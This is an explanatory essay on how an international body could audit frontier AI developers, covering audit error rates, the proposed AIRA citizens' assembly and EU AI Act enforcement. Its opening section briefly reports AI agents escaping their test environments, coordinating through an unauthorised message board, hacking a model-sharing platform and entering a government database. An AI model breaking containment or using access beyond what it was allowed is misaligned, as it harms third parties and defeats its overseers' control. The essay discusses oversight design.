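# Auditing AI companies under a global regime: how compliance rulings and penalties would work

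## What an international body that audits AI companies would do

An international AI audit body would be a permanent organisation that checks whether the companies building the most capable AI models follow a shared set of safety rules, declares each company compliant or non-compliant, and imposes consequences based on the result. No such body exists, but governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed versions of it. Organisations in other fields already do comparable work. Inspectors visit nuclear plants, a global agency polices drug testing in sport, and engineers check garment factories under agreements with clothing brands.

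The body would audit AI developers, meaning firms that train advanced general-purpose models. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and summarise a contract without anyone rebuilding it for each task. People in the field call the most capable models "frontier" models.

Interest in outside checks grew in 2026 after several accidents. In July a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by the American company OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, recounts the episode and adds that Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health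 statistics. Australia has no inspectors inside OpenAI. The argument for international audits is roughly that a test can go wrong in one country and cause damage in another, whose government had no say in how the company ran the test.

### One case in five steps

Suppose the rules require developers to test a model's hacking ability only on machines with no route to the internet, and a developer called Company A is due for an audit. In an audit, someone outside the company's staff carries out a structured check of whether the company meets the rules.

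1. **Evidence.** The auditors ask for network logs, look at how Company A set up its test machines, and interview the engineers. Much depends on what they can demand. If Company A may hand over a summary in place of the logs, the auditors know what Company A has decided to tell them and not a great deal more.

2. **Finding.** The auditors conclude that on three days in March a test machine had a working outside connection. This is a conclusion about facts. Nobody has yet decided whether the connection broke the rule, and Company A may reply that it carried only software updates, which the rule permits.

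3. **Ruling.** The executive body, the permanent organisation that applies the rules, reads the finding, hears Company A's reply and decides whether the facts amount to a breach. Its formal declaration that Company A is compliant or non-compliant is the ruling.

4. **Penalty or reward.** A ruling of non-compliance might bring a fine, the loss of some right, or exclusion from a market. A ruling of compliance might bring lighter inspection, access to a market, or a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that has met a stated standard. Rewards are easy to forget here. Without them, a developer that follows every rule gets nothing from the regime except the bill for the audit.

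5. **Appeal.** Company A takes the ruling to people who had no part in it. It can dispute the facts, the reading of the rule or the size of the penalty.

The appeal creates a timing problem that is worse for AI than for most industries, because developers replace their models so quickly. If the penalty is suspended during an appeal that takes a year, an order to withdraw a model may take effect when hardly anyone still uses it. If the penalty applies at once and Company A then wins, it can't recover the months of lost sales.

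### Why a finding should not count as a ruling

It would be quicker to skip the third step and punish whatever the auditors find. Some invented numbers show the trouble with that.

Suppose 2 of 20 developers are in breach, and auditors catch 80% of breaches but wrongly flag 10% of compliant developers. On average they will flag 1.6 of the 2 developers in breach (80% of 2) and 1.8 of the 18 compliant ones (10% of 18). That makes 3.4 flags, of which 1.6, or 47%, are correct. A body that treated each flag as a ruling would punish compliant companies slightly more often than guilty ones. It would have an 85% chance of punishing at least one compliant developer in each round of audits.

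Compliant developers outnumber the others nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces as many false flags as a high detection rate among the few in breach produces correct ones. If 10 of the 20 developers were in breach, the same auditors would flag 8 of them and only 1 compliant developer, and 89% of flags would be correct. As more developers comply, each flag becomes less likely to be correct.

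A second check raises the share of correct flags from 47% to 88%. A different team, with the same error rates and no knowledge of the first team's reasoning, re-examines every developer the first team flagged, and the executive body rules against a developer only if both teams agree. Of the developers the first team flagged, 1.28 of the 1.6 guilty ones and 0.18 of the 1.8 compliant ones remain.

Two teams that must agree miss an average of 0.72 of the 2 breaches, or more than a third, compared with 0.4 for one team. A body that worried mainly about missed breaches could instead have both teams examine every company and act when either raises a flag. It would then miss almost no breaches but punish a great many compliant companies.

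| Rule for acting against a developer | Guilty developers flagged | Compliant developers flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team flags it | 1.6 | 1.8 | 47% | 0.4 |
| Both teams flag it | 1.28 | 0.18 | 88% | 0.72 |
| Either team flags it | 1.92 | 3.42 | 36% | 0.08 |

These figures hold only if the second check is independent. Suppose half of the wrongly flagged developers have badly labelled logs that would mislead any reader. The second team then repeats those mistakes, so on average about 0.99 compliant developers stay flagged instead of 0.18, and the share of correct flags reaches only 56%. A second team is therefore much more useful if it gathers its own evidence, or at least hears the company's explanation of the logs, than if it only rereads the first team's file.

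How many missed breaches are tolerable depends on how much harm a breach can do. Missing a third of late forms hardly matters, but missing a third of the cases where an AI agent escapes onto the internet is alarming. For breaches that serious, a body might reasonably act on a finding alone and leave heavy penalties until the ruling, provided that the early action imposes little burden and is easy to undo, such as a return visit or a short hold on a release.

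### Why the rule-writers do not judge cases

In this design, a separate assembly writes the rules and takes no part in individual cases. The executive body applies the rules but cannot change them.

The main reason is that a body that both writes and applies the rules can change a rule to fit the defendant. If Company A's outside connection turns out to be legal, an executive body that also writes rules could "clarify" that it never was, and Company A would face a penalty for breaking a rule that did not exist in March. Letting the assembly decide cases as well as write rules is probably as serious a worry. Company A's home government may have a vote there, which it could trade in someone else's case for leniency in Company A's. Such bargaining is normal, even healthy, when states are settling general rules, but it is hard to defend when they are deciding whether a particular company did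 what it is accused of.

The separation makes outdated rules slower to fix, and AI makes this problem worse. The people who notice that a rule is out of date are usually the ones applying it, and they have to wait for the assembly to meet. Something similar has already happened in the European Union, where the AI Act generally exempts testing that a company does before it releases a model. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, the breach therefore fell into a murky area for the officials who enforce the Act, according to New York Times reporting that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. An assembly can reduce the problem by writing broad duties ("keep test systems contained") and leaving the technical detail to the executive body. But writing the detail is a form of rule-making, so the more of it the executive body does, the less separate the two roles become.

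### Three sources of power over a company

Company A would also need a reason to let the auditors in. An outside body can be given power over a company in three ways.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes and the state's authorities and courts enforce. Companies have to obey it whether or not they agreed to it, but in practice it only reaches those that operate in the state's territory or want to sell there. The EU's powers over AI developers come from statutes, and they reach many developers because few want to give up such a large market. But other countries have no vote on the EU's rules.

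Under a treaty, states make promises to one another, and an international body deals mainly with the states. If that body rules that a company is non-compliant, the company may face no consequences until its own government acts under its own law. This works well enough while the government is willing to enforce the rulings, but a government may value its leading AI company more than the treaty. States can also decline to join the treaty or leave it. The draft treaties for an AI agency all have to address these problems.

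The third source is a contract. Company A signs a document accepting the rules, the audits and the penalties, and agrees to settle disputes by arbitration. Private judges then decide any dispute, and their decision binds both sides. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, national courts enforce arbitration awards from abroad. A panel in Geneva could order Company A to pay, and a court in California could enforce the order, without any new treaty on AI. But Company A needs a reason to sign. A cloud provider, an insurer or a large customer could perhaps provide one by refusing to deal with companies outside the scheme. A public pledge is weaker than a contract unless someone can take the company to court or arbitration for breaking it. The agreement that American AI executives signed with President Donald Trump in September 2026 focused mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times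 reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The three can work together. For instance, a legislature could pass a statute that lets only signatories of the contract sell models in its country.

### Six questions for any such regime

Regimes of this kind differ a good deal in their written rules. The same six questions can be used to compare them, whether the regime is a proposed AI agency or a nuclear inspectorate with decades of practice.

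1. Who writes the rules, and do the same people apply them?
2. What evidence can auditors get? They may see only documents that the company selects, or they may have logs, staff and the model itself.
3. Who rules? It could be the auditors' superiors, a board of government delegates, or judges.
4. What follows from a ruling? A penalty may apply automatically, or it may need a further decision that someone can block.
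5. Who hears appeals, and does the penalty wait for them?
6. Why does anyone obey?

A carefully designed regime is most likely to fail on the last question, because the answer depends less on its design than on who wants access to which market and what powerful states will tolerate.

### The call of September 2026 and the reaction to it

On 21 September 2026, the office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), listing leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The Dutch government released the statement a day later with 21 countries listed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The countries listed include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

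The signatories asked companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

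The request is modest because verification covers only one or perhaps two of the five steps, evidence and findings. The text doesn't mention rulings, penalties or appeals. Stanciuc describes a body that would "verify compliance", but the phrase in the Finnish text is "enable verification", which could also describe an office that only supplies test methods to national authorities. The signatories also propose that one institution both set the standards and enable verification, with no separate assembly. It is probably a mistake to read too much into the wording of a one-page statement that some twenty governments had to accept. But a government could sign it without agreeing that anyone should ever penalise a company.

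The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The United States and China matter most because they lead the technology, and a treaty without them would not include the home governments of most leading developers.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly that same day, Trump called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). On 23 September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). However, the administration does not reject every arrangement with other states. The Center on International Cooperation notes a narrow deal between the US and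 China on AI incidents.

China's position is less clear. The Irish Times, in *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), described China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. But at the Security Council, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against technological cliques that force other countries to take sides.

Oddly, American companies at that meeting were asking for what their government had just turned down. Dario Amodei, head of the developer Anthropic, urged states to agree on common testing standards and to work out how to verify what models can do. OpenAI had gone further in June, when it called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development if necessary, as Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Supporting such a body in general commits a company to little until the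 body has rules and the company has an audit date.

In November, three of the absentees, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, joined six other states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. The signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards and accepted independent evaluation by third parties. But national authorities are to set or recognise the standards and provide the oversight, and the declaration creates no international body.

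On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to set up a multilateral framework by the following year, backed by independent oversight, The Brussels Times reported. Two days later, a UN committee approved a much milder draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military uses of AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union, whose Commission president signed the September call, had both objected to the draft.

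## The proposed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority

The Artificial Intelligence Regulation Authority (AIRA) is a proposed body with an assembly that writes rules for AI companies, a committee that audits the companies and rules on their compliance, and arbitrators who settle disputes. It has no official standing. The drafters call AIRA an existing nonprofit organisation, but their constitution, which someone posted on the document-sharing site Issuu, names no staff, funder, member company or supporting government. The proposal is still worth examining because it separates writing rules from auditing and punishment, which the governments' call of September 2026 did not.

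The constitution is unsigned. It most likely came out of a Yale University course in spring 2023. Its bibliography includes a link through Yale's library login, several sources with access dates in April 2023, and the twelfth lecture in a Yale series called "Politics without Politicians", which Hélène Landemore gave that February. Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, founded a research programme on citizens' assemblies there and advised OpenAI in 2023 on its programme for gathering public input. She probably didn't write the constitution herself, since it refers to her in the third person and once calls her "Helen".

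### An assembly of 1,170 people

AIRA's General Assembly would have 1,170 members, six from each of 195 countries, chosen by lottery, a method political theorists call sortition. Organisers would draw six random points in each country, using NASA data on where people live, and a field team would recruit one person at each point. The 195 countries seem to be the 193 member states of the United Nations plus Taiwan and Kosovo, though according to a footnote, AIRA might have to treat Taiwan as part of China if it wanted any influence over Chinese companies.

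Members would meet in person for two weeks, for about seven hours a day, on a salary in line with UN pay. They would spend roughly the first week settling in and studying, and the second deliberating. Companies could present their views at the opening and submit them in writing afterwards. Experts would explain the technology and join the discussions but would not vote. The final text would need the support of two thirds of the members taking part, which is 780 votes at full attendance. Any later session would have 1,170 new members.

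If every member spoke in turn during the second week, each would get only two and a half minutes, so most of the discussion would have to take place in small groups under professional facilitators. AIRA would pick the facilitators at random from a screened pool, and members could replace them by a simple majority vote.

The drafters settled on six people per country partly because a sample of 1,067 is enough to describe a huge population to within three percentage points. But that figure assumes that everyone in the world has the same chance of selection, and six seats per country gives someone in a small island state a far better chance than someone in India. China and India have about a third of the world's people and would have 12 seats, or 1%. If a pollster used the assembly to estimate world opinion on an evenly divided question, those 12 people alone would produce a margin of error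 of more than nine points. (China's six stand for about 17.5% of humanity and India's six for about 16.3%, and 1.96 × √(0.25 × (0.175² + 0.163²) ÷ 6) is roughly 0.096.)

Every country would get the same number of seats, as in the UN General Assembly, so that the largest can't dominate. The principle is respectable, but it doesn't produce a representative sample. The United States and China, home to most leading developers, would have 12 seats between them. The assembly could therefore impose rules on those developers with almost no votes from the two countries whose courts would be most useful in enforcing them.

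Recruitment may also be harder than the proposal assumes. The proposal rejects a separate assembly in each country because only 24 of the 195 are full democracies and the others would be unlikely to host one. But AIRA's field teams would have to recruit in all 195, and a government that won't host a citizens' assembly can also refuse someone an exit visa or put forward its own candidate.

### The case for drawing lots

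Landemore argues that elections favor people with money, confidence and a liking for attention. In her view, parliaments therefore fill up with people who are richer and pushier than the public, and laws tend to follow the preferences of the rich. She prefers lotteries, which also bring in shy people and poor people. She draws on the work of Scott Page at the University of Michigan to argue that a group whose members think differently can solve some hard problems better than a group of the cleverest people, who are likely to think alike. Nwanevu (2026) sets out this argument in *Can We Save Democracy?*, a critical review of Landemore's latest book, along with Landemore's count of more than 700 assemblies chosen by lottery in over 50 countries by 2023. The AIRA proposal adds that members with no campaign to finance and no political career to protect give lobbyists less leverage.

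The usual objection is that people without training can't write good rules on a technical subject. Landemore replies that an assembly should keep experts "on tap, not on top", and that its diversity makes up for much of what individual members don't know. There is some evidence for this from France, where 185 citizens chosen by lot worked through the medical and moral questions of end-of-life care. In *Policy by the People*, another review of the same book, Porter calls Landemore's account of that assembly inspiring, but notes a lack of evidence that any assembly with the final say on a pressing national issue has clearly succeeded. In the French and Irish cases, politicians decided what to do with the recommendations.

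The objection applies more strongly to AIRA than to the French and Irish assemblies, because they met over many weekends and AIRA's members would have two weeks. The members would also have to set the punishments and rewards, which the constitution leaves to each piece of legislation. Writing a workable schedule of fines is harder than agreeing that companies should keep dangerous tests contained.

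Self-selection is a separate problem, which the political scientist Christopher Achen raised in a symposium on Landemore's earlier book, *Open Democracy*. In Iceland 80% of the people drawn declined to take part, and in Canada and the Netherlands well over 90% did. Well-educated people held more than double their proportionate share of seats in the Dutch assembly and two Canadian ones. If 90% refused, AIRA's field teams would have to ask about 11,700 people, and those free to leave home for two weeks to discuss AI would hardly be typical.

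Landemore answered that organisers can correct much of the distortion with quotas, pay and childcare, and that elected chambers are far less representative. Both points seem right for a national assembly. However, AIRA's lottery only selects a place, where a field team must then find a person, and six seats are too few for quotas on age, education and income within a country.

Nwanevu objects that two random assemblies given the same question might reach different answers, and it would then be hard to say which represented the public. This would also be a practical problem for AIRA, since each assembly could undo the last one's rules. Chance in selecting members accounts for only a small part of this problem. If 70% of all potential members would support a rule after hearing the arguments, and each voted independently, an assembly of 1,170 would reach 780 votes about 99% of the time. The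 odds approach 50% only when support is close to two thirds.

But people who have spent two weeks in the same room don't vote independently. Porter retells Landemore's story of a surgeon she calls Omar, who shouted at experts in the French climate assembly and won the respect of the other members. Another assembly may not have a member like him.

Voters also cannot remove members chosen by lottery. Vandamme's *Citizens' assemblies and accountability* summarises Landemore's reply, which is that accountability matters for good government but does not determine whether a system is democratic. In her view, democrats should first choose the most inclusive and equal institutions and then work out how to hold the members to account, possibly with juries, also drawn by lot, that review their conduct. AIRA's drafters go further and argue that reasoning in public holds members to account more powerfully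 than elections do. This is hard to believe, because the members will never have to face the public again.

Vandamme distinguishes accountability through sanctions, which suits people who have a lot of power and are at risk of corruption, from accountability through trust, which suits people who are likely to do the job properly anyway. Trust arguably suits someone who serves for two weeks and helps to write general rules. AIRA's constitution provides no sanctions, although they are the appropriate form of accountability for someone who may sit for years and can fine a company.

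### The Governance Committee

That power would belong to AIRA's Governance Committee, its executive body. The committee would have 25 members, a number based on the usual size of national cabinets, so that it could decide faster than the assembly. It would audit companies, rule on whether they comply, and issue the rewards and penalties that the assembly's rules specify.

A committee can't propose rules, and it has to keep its distance from the assembly unless the assembly calls it to testify. If it wants an outdated rule changed, it has to wait until the assembly meets and asks for its testimony.

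Committee members need a nomination and then the votes of two thirds of the assembly. The constitution doesn't specify who makes the nominations, which matters because the assembly would probably confirm most of whatever list it received. An assembly of strangers can't know which 25 experts to trust, and spending an hour on each candidate would take up a quarter of its session.

There is no rule on conflicts of interest either. Experts have no vote in the assembly, partly so that people from AI companies can't vote on rules that would profit them. But the committee has no such restriction. Its members must have expertise, and many of the best-qualified candidates will have worked for a developer or hope to.

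AIRA's drafters would select the committee by expertise because they regard its work as carrying out decisions, which calls for efficiency more than deliberation. They also argue that the confirmation vote gives the committee the assembly's confidence. Selecting by expertise is reasonable for audits, since an auditor of an AI developer must be able to read a network log, but it is less convincing for rulings. Ethan Leib, a law professor who contributed to the symposium that Mansbridge introduced, suggested that citizens chosen by lot may do better at structured questions of fact, as jurors do, than at open-ended policy. AIRA's drafters instead give open-ended policy to the citizens and questions of fact to the experts.

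A different split might work better. Experts could do the audit and write up the finding, and a panel drawn by lot could hear the auditors and the company before ruling. The people who made the finding would then no longer decide whether it justified a penalty. These panels would be slower, and companies might fear that ordinary people would be hostile to them. But jurors already decide cases about medicine and accounting that they knew nothing about beforehand.

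### From a filing to a fine

Suppose Company A, the hypothetical developer with the connected test machine, has joined AIRA, and the assembly has set a $5 million fine for such a connection.

Company A must first provide evidence that it complies. The AIRA proposal suggests structured filings and reports that the general public may audit. For example, a security researcher in Nairobi reads Company A's filing, sees that a test machine received software updates in March, and asks how that was possible without a connection. The committee takes up the question, concludes that the machine was online, declares Company A non-compliant and fines it $5 million.

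If Company A keeps breaking the rule, the matter becomes a formal dispute between AIRA and the company and goes to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, those two name a third to lead the panel, and the three decide the case. Courts can then enforce the award in any of the 172 countries that the drafters count as members of the New York Convention. It is unclear whether courts would enforce a penalty as they would a commercial debt, and the same question arises for the factory safety accord in Bangladesh.

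Public filings are probably the best part of this procedure. They require very little work from AIRA, and they let outsiders catch things that a committee of 25 would miss. But rivals and hackers can read the filings too, so companies have good reasons, some of them legitimate, to leave out the details that matter most. Outsiders can also check only what a company discloses, so the researcher would not have known to ask about Company A's updates if the filing hadn't mentioned them.

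The committee might not do much better, because the constitution gives it no stated power to enter premises or inspect a model. Without such powers, it would mostly audit documents. The assembly could perhaps add them, because each rule determines what form the evidence takes, and EU law already gives the European Commission similar powers.

The constitution also doesn't set a standard of proof, which is how sure the committee must be before it rules against a company. If the committee thought it 60% likely that the machine was online, that would be enough in most civil courts but far too little for a criminal conviction. The committee could therefore apply the civil standard to one company and the criminal standard to another, and neither would have grounds to complain.

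The proposal also sets no scale of fines. It leaves the amounts to the assembly's legislation, without capping them or requiring the assembly to consider a company's size or whether the breach was deliberate. A flat fine of $5 million could bankrupt a start-up but would have little effect on the largest developers.

The most serious gap for Company A is that the proposal is unclear about when a company can appeal. One passage provides for arbitration of repeated infractions, while another provides for arbitration of disputes over non-compliance in general. On the narrower reading, Company A couldn't challenge its first fine, even an unjust one, and no one outside the committee would hear its case until it was fined again. On the broader reading, it could contest every fine, but the text doesn't specify whether it would have to pay in the meantime.

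Another drawback of arbitration is that a new panel forms for each dispute, and panels with different members can read the same rule differently. Arbitration also usually takes place in private, so one company might never learn why another won its case. The drafters favor new panels because they avoid the cost of a permanent court and the suspicions of bias that follow the International Criminal Court.

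### A permanent committee under a temporary assembly

The constitution sets no terms of office for the committee and no procedure for removing a member, even one who protects a former employer. The assembly can, however, vote out a facilitator who mishandles a discussion.

If the committee fined one developer and overlooked the same breach at another, the assembly members who confirmed the committee would have left long before. The next assembly might meet in three months or in three years, because AIRA's sessions depend on public demand and on how the agenda develops. Its members would not have seen the committee at work, and they would have two weeks to learn about AI, hear from companies, write rules and, if anyone raised it, review the committee's record. The committee's own members would be best placed to inform them about that record.

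It isn't clear who calls the assembly either. The passage on setting the agenda refers to staff, senior management and board members, none of whom appear in AIRA's structure. Of the three branches, only the committee is in office between sessions, so it could easily end up deciding when the assembly, its own supervisor, meets.

The proposal acknowledges that a body whose members change every two weeks might keep starting from scratch, but relies on its expert advisers to provide continuity. This makes the supervision problem worse, because the advisers, who are not chosen by lot, would then have all the experience.

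In *Open Democracy*, Landemore considers a version of this worry, that citizens would be "too easily captured by the staff of enduring administrative superstructures", or by experts and lobbyists. Equality by Lot's *Landemore* (2021), a review on a blog that favours sortition, quotes the passage and reports that she replies with examples of citizens who were not naive about experts. The reviewer considers a few examples a weak answer, but argues that elections are no cure, because elected politicians are professionals with interests of their own. A commenter makes what may be the better point, that the successful assemblies only gave advice, so lobbyists had little reason to spend money on manipulating them. Lobbyists would have good reason to manipulate an assembly that could set fines for the world's AI companies, and even more reason to manipulate a permanent committee that imposed them.

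In her reply to the symposium, Landemore said she would accept an elected executive as long as it was "clearly subordinated to Parliament". AIRA's committee is formally subordinate to the assembly, because it can't write rules and the assembly can amend the constitution. But the assembly has little control over the committee in practice if it isn't in session for most of the year.

Vandamme describes East Belgium's permanent Citizen Council, in which ordinary citizens supervise the region's citizens' assemblies, and Terrill Bouricius's proposal for a separate citizens' body to check that others follow the rules. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) recommends bringing former members of citizens' assemblies into the body that governs a global process on AI. AIRA could ask 30 former members to serve for a year with overlapping terms.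 They could read the committee's files, call the assembly into session, and suspend a committee member until the assembly met.

The drafters rejected staggered rotation for the assembly because full rotation gives every member equal time, but staggered terms can do the same. The better objection is that lobbyists would also target 30 people with real power over the committee. Still, it would be harder to win over 30 people whose terms soon end than a committee that no one watches.

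### Why a company would submit

AIRA's arbitration binds only companies that submit to its jurisdiction, so a company can avoid the whole arrangement by staying out. The proposal is also inconsistent about whether AIRA makes binding rules. The section on jurisdiction repeatedly says that AIRA will "recommend regulation" for companies, but the proposal later describes the assembly passing legislation and the committee imposing fines. Perhaps the rules are meant to bind members and serve as recommendations to everyone else, which would be coherent, but this is a guess.

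The drafters expect companies to join for several reasons. Customers spend more with companies they trust, so membership should pay for itself. Once one company joins, the others will look less trustworthy by comparison. A single international code would be simpler than a different one in each country. An outside body would also take the blame for hard ethical choices that companies would rather not make. As evidence of demand, they mention that representatives of Meta, Facebook's owner, wanted councils or other bodies to discuss standards.

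The point about blame is shrewd, and it may explain why some developers have asked for regulation. But a company can want rules without wanting to be fined, and a body that discusses standards is very different from one that can impose penalties.

The argument from trust has a different weakness, which is that the companies that most need auditing have the least reason to join. Suppose membership costs $20 million a year in filings and staff. A careful company expects a 10% chance each year of a $50 million fine, and a careless one expects a 50% chance. To break even, the careful company needs its customers' trust to add $25 million to its annual profit, while the careless one needs $45 million. The constitution also doesn't prevent a member from leaving when it sees a large fine coming, and it doesn't call for governments or large customers to shut out non-members.

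Landemore's own plans have all been less elaborate. In June 2023, Landemore and colleagues suggested that the UN commission a global assembly to agree on the limits of AI and a universal bill of rights, and that local assemblies write the specific policies. They did not describe any auditors or penalties.

In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore proposes a worldwide consultation run through AI chatbots, followed by online deliberation among the participants, national and local assemblies, and finally a global assembly. The result would be a constitution for AI that, much like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, no court could enforce. Governments and companies that violated it would damage their reputations, and those that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to favourable deals on computing power and chips. She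 doesn't explain who would organise the exclusion. Still, the threat of losing chips might influence a developer more than AIRA's fines would, because a developer can avoid the fines by not signing but can't train a model without chips.

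## How the European Commission investigates and fines AI model providers

The European Union already runs a system much like the one in the AIRA proposal. A legislature wrote the rules, a permanent executive applies them to companies from many countries, and a court hears appeals. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, adopted the AI Act in 2024. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models through its AI Office, which has had full powers since 2 August 2026. Under EU law, an AI developer becomes a "provider" when it places a model on the EU market.

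A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin quoted by the technology news site The Next Web, warns that being based in the US offers no protection. But American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so a developer with no assets or customers in Europe could ignore a fine.

The EU separates rule-making from enforcement less than AIRA does. The Commission proposes EU legislation, which the Parliament and the Council then amend and adopt. It also writes the detailed procedure for its own cases, with oversight from a committee of member state officials. This means the people who see a rule failing can help change it, which AIRA's committee could not do, but it also gives the enforcer influence over the rules it enforces.

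### From a request for documents to a fine

Providers of the most advanced models have the strictest duties and must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions nuclear and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

If Company A sells its models in Europe, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the company's documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. The Commission may first hold an informal exchange, which the Act calls a structured dialogue.

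If a provider's answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. It can also do this to investigate a large-scale risk, for instance after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask Company A to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a company that refuses one risks a fine. Company A can also offer commitments, such as a new containment procedure, and the Commission can make them binding and end the matter.

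According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, an online version of the amended Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules, gave false or incomplete information, failed to carry out a corrective measure, or withheld access to a model. The Commission therefore cannot fine a provider for a mistake that a careful company might also have made.

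The maximum fine is the same for obstruction as for a breach of the safety rules. If the fine for obstruction were much lower, a company with a serious breach to hide could turn the evaluators away and pay the smaller fine. It may still be tempted to refuse, because a proven breach could bring lawsuits from injured parties and a refusal probably wouldn't.

The Commission doesn't have to take these steps in order. It can fine a provider for giving a misleading answer to its first request, and it can use its investigative powers before it formally opens a case.

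Until August 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, while Anthropic held back its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials. The EU asked for months before Anthropic agreed in June, according to The Next Web. During those months, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the AI Office would ensure it got access once its powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

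### What the evaluators can see

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out the detailed procedure. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, so that a provider can't technically comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing.

Evaluators can ask for far more access than customers get, including access to the source code, the computers that host the model, and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. They can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while it runs. They can have every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the regulation doesn't limit them to that.

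Staff-level access matters because the public version of a model usually has filters around it. If Company A's public model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an outsider can't easily tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the answer. AIRA's public filings wouldn't show which it was, but an employee may be able to switch the filter off and find out.

An audit that leaked a model's weights could do more harm than the violation under investigation, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its provider. Outside experts must therefore maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing the experts. Evaluating the model on the provider's own machines would probably be safer. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, which may mean something similar.

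The Commission can also order a provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise Company A could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them correctly. But without logs, Company A has no record of its own to dispute the result with. If the evaluators report that the model wrote working attack code in 30 of 100 attempts, the company needs the prompts and settings to check the claim, and it can get them only from the Commission.

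An evaluation may show what Company A's model can do today, but it can't establish past events, such as whether a test machine was online for three days in March. That evidence is in the network logs, which the Commission must normally request from the company. The Act doesn't provide for unannounced office searches like those the Commission's competition inspectors carry out. Company A still chooses which files to hand over, although it now risks a fine if its selection is misleading.

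### Who counts as independent

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months.

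The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies anyone. A stricter rule might leave too few people to do the work, because people who can test advanced models have often learned how by testing them for the companies. Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, co-founded Apollo Research, a safety organisation that has tested OpenAI's models in cooperation with the company. The Commission would have to take that into account before appointing Apollo to examine an OpenAI model.

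Company A can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard makes it harder to delay an audit by challenging the expert. It also means that a reasonable but unproven suspicion of bias may not be enough to remove the expert.

### Company A's chance to answer

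Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send Company A its preliminary findings, which correspond to the "finding" stage described earlier. The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing and can ask for more time. The reply can be up to 50 pages, not counting evidence in annexes. The procedure doesn't include an oral hearing, unlike the one for EU competition cases.

Three weeks is short for a dispute about whether a connection carried anything besides software updates. But Company A will usually have known about the investigation for months, because the requests for information come first.

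The company can also see the evidence against it, but only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other people's secrets redacted. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance can normally read the rest of the file unredacted, but they can't share its contents with the company.

This could be awkward in a technical case. Suppose a cloud provider has given the Commission its own record of Company A's network traffic. An outside expert may spot an entry that looks damning but be unable to show it to a Company A engineer who could explain it in a minute. The expert has a week after getting access to request a version that the company may see, but the Commission grants such requests only exceptionally.

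If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case with a formal decision, but nothing in the procedure declares Company A compliant. The Commission can reopen the case if, among other things, the company breaks its commitments, its information turns out to be incomplete or false, or the risks from the model change significantly. This seems sensible for a technology that changes so fast, but Company A never gets a result it can show customers as proof of compliance.

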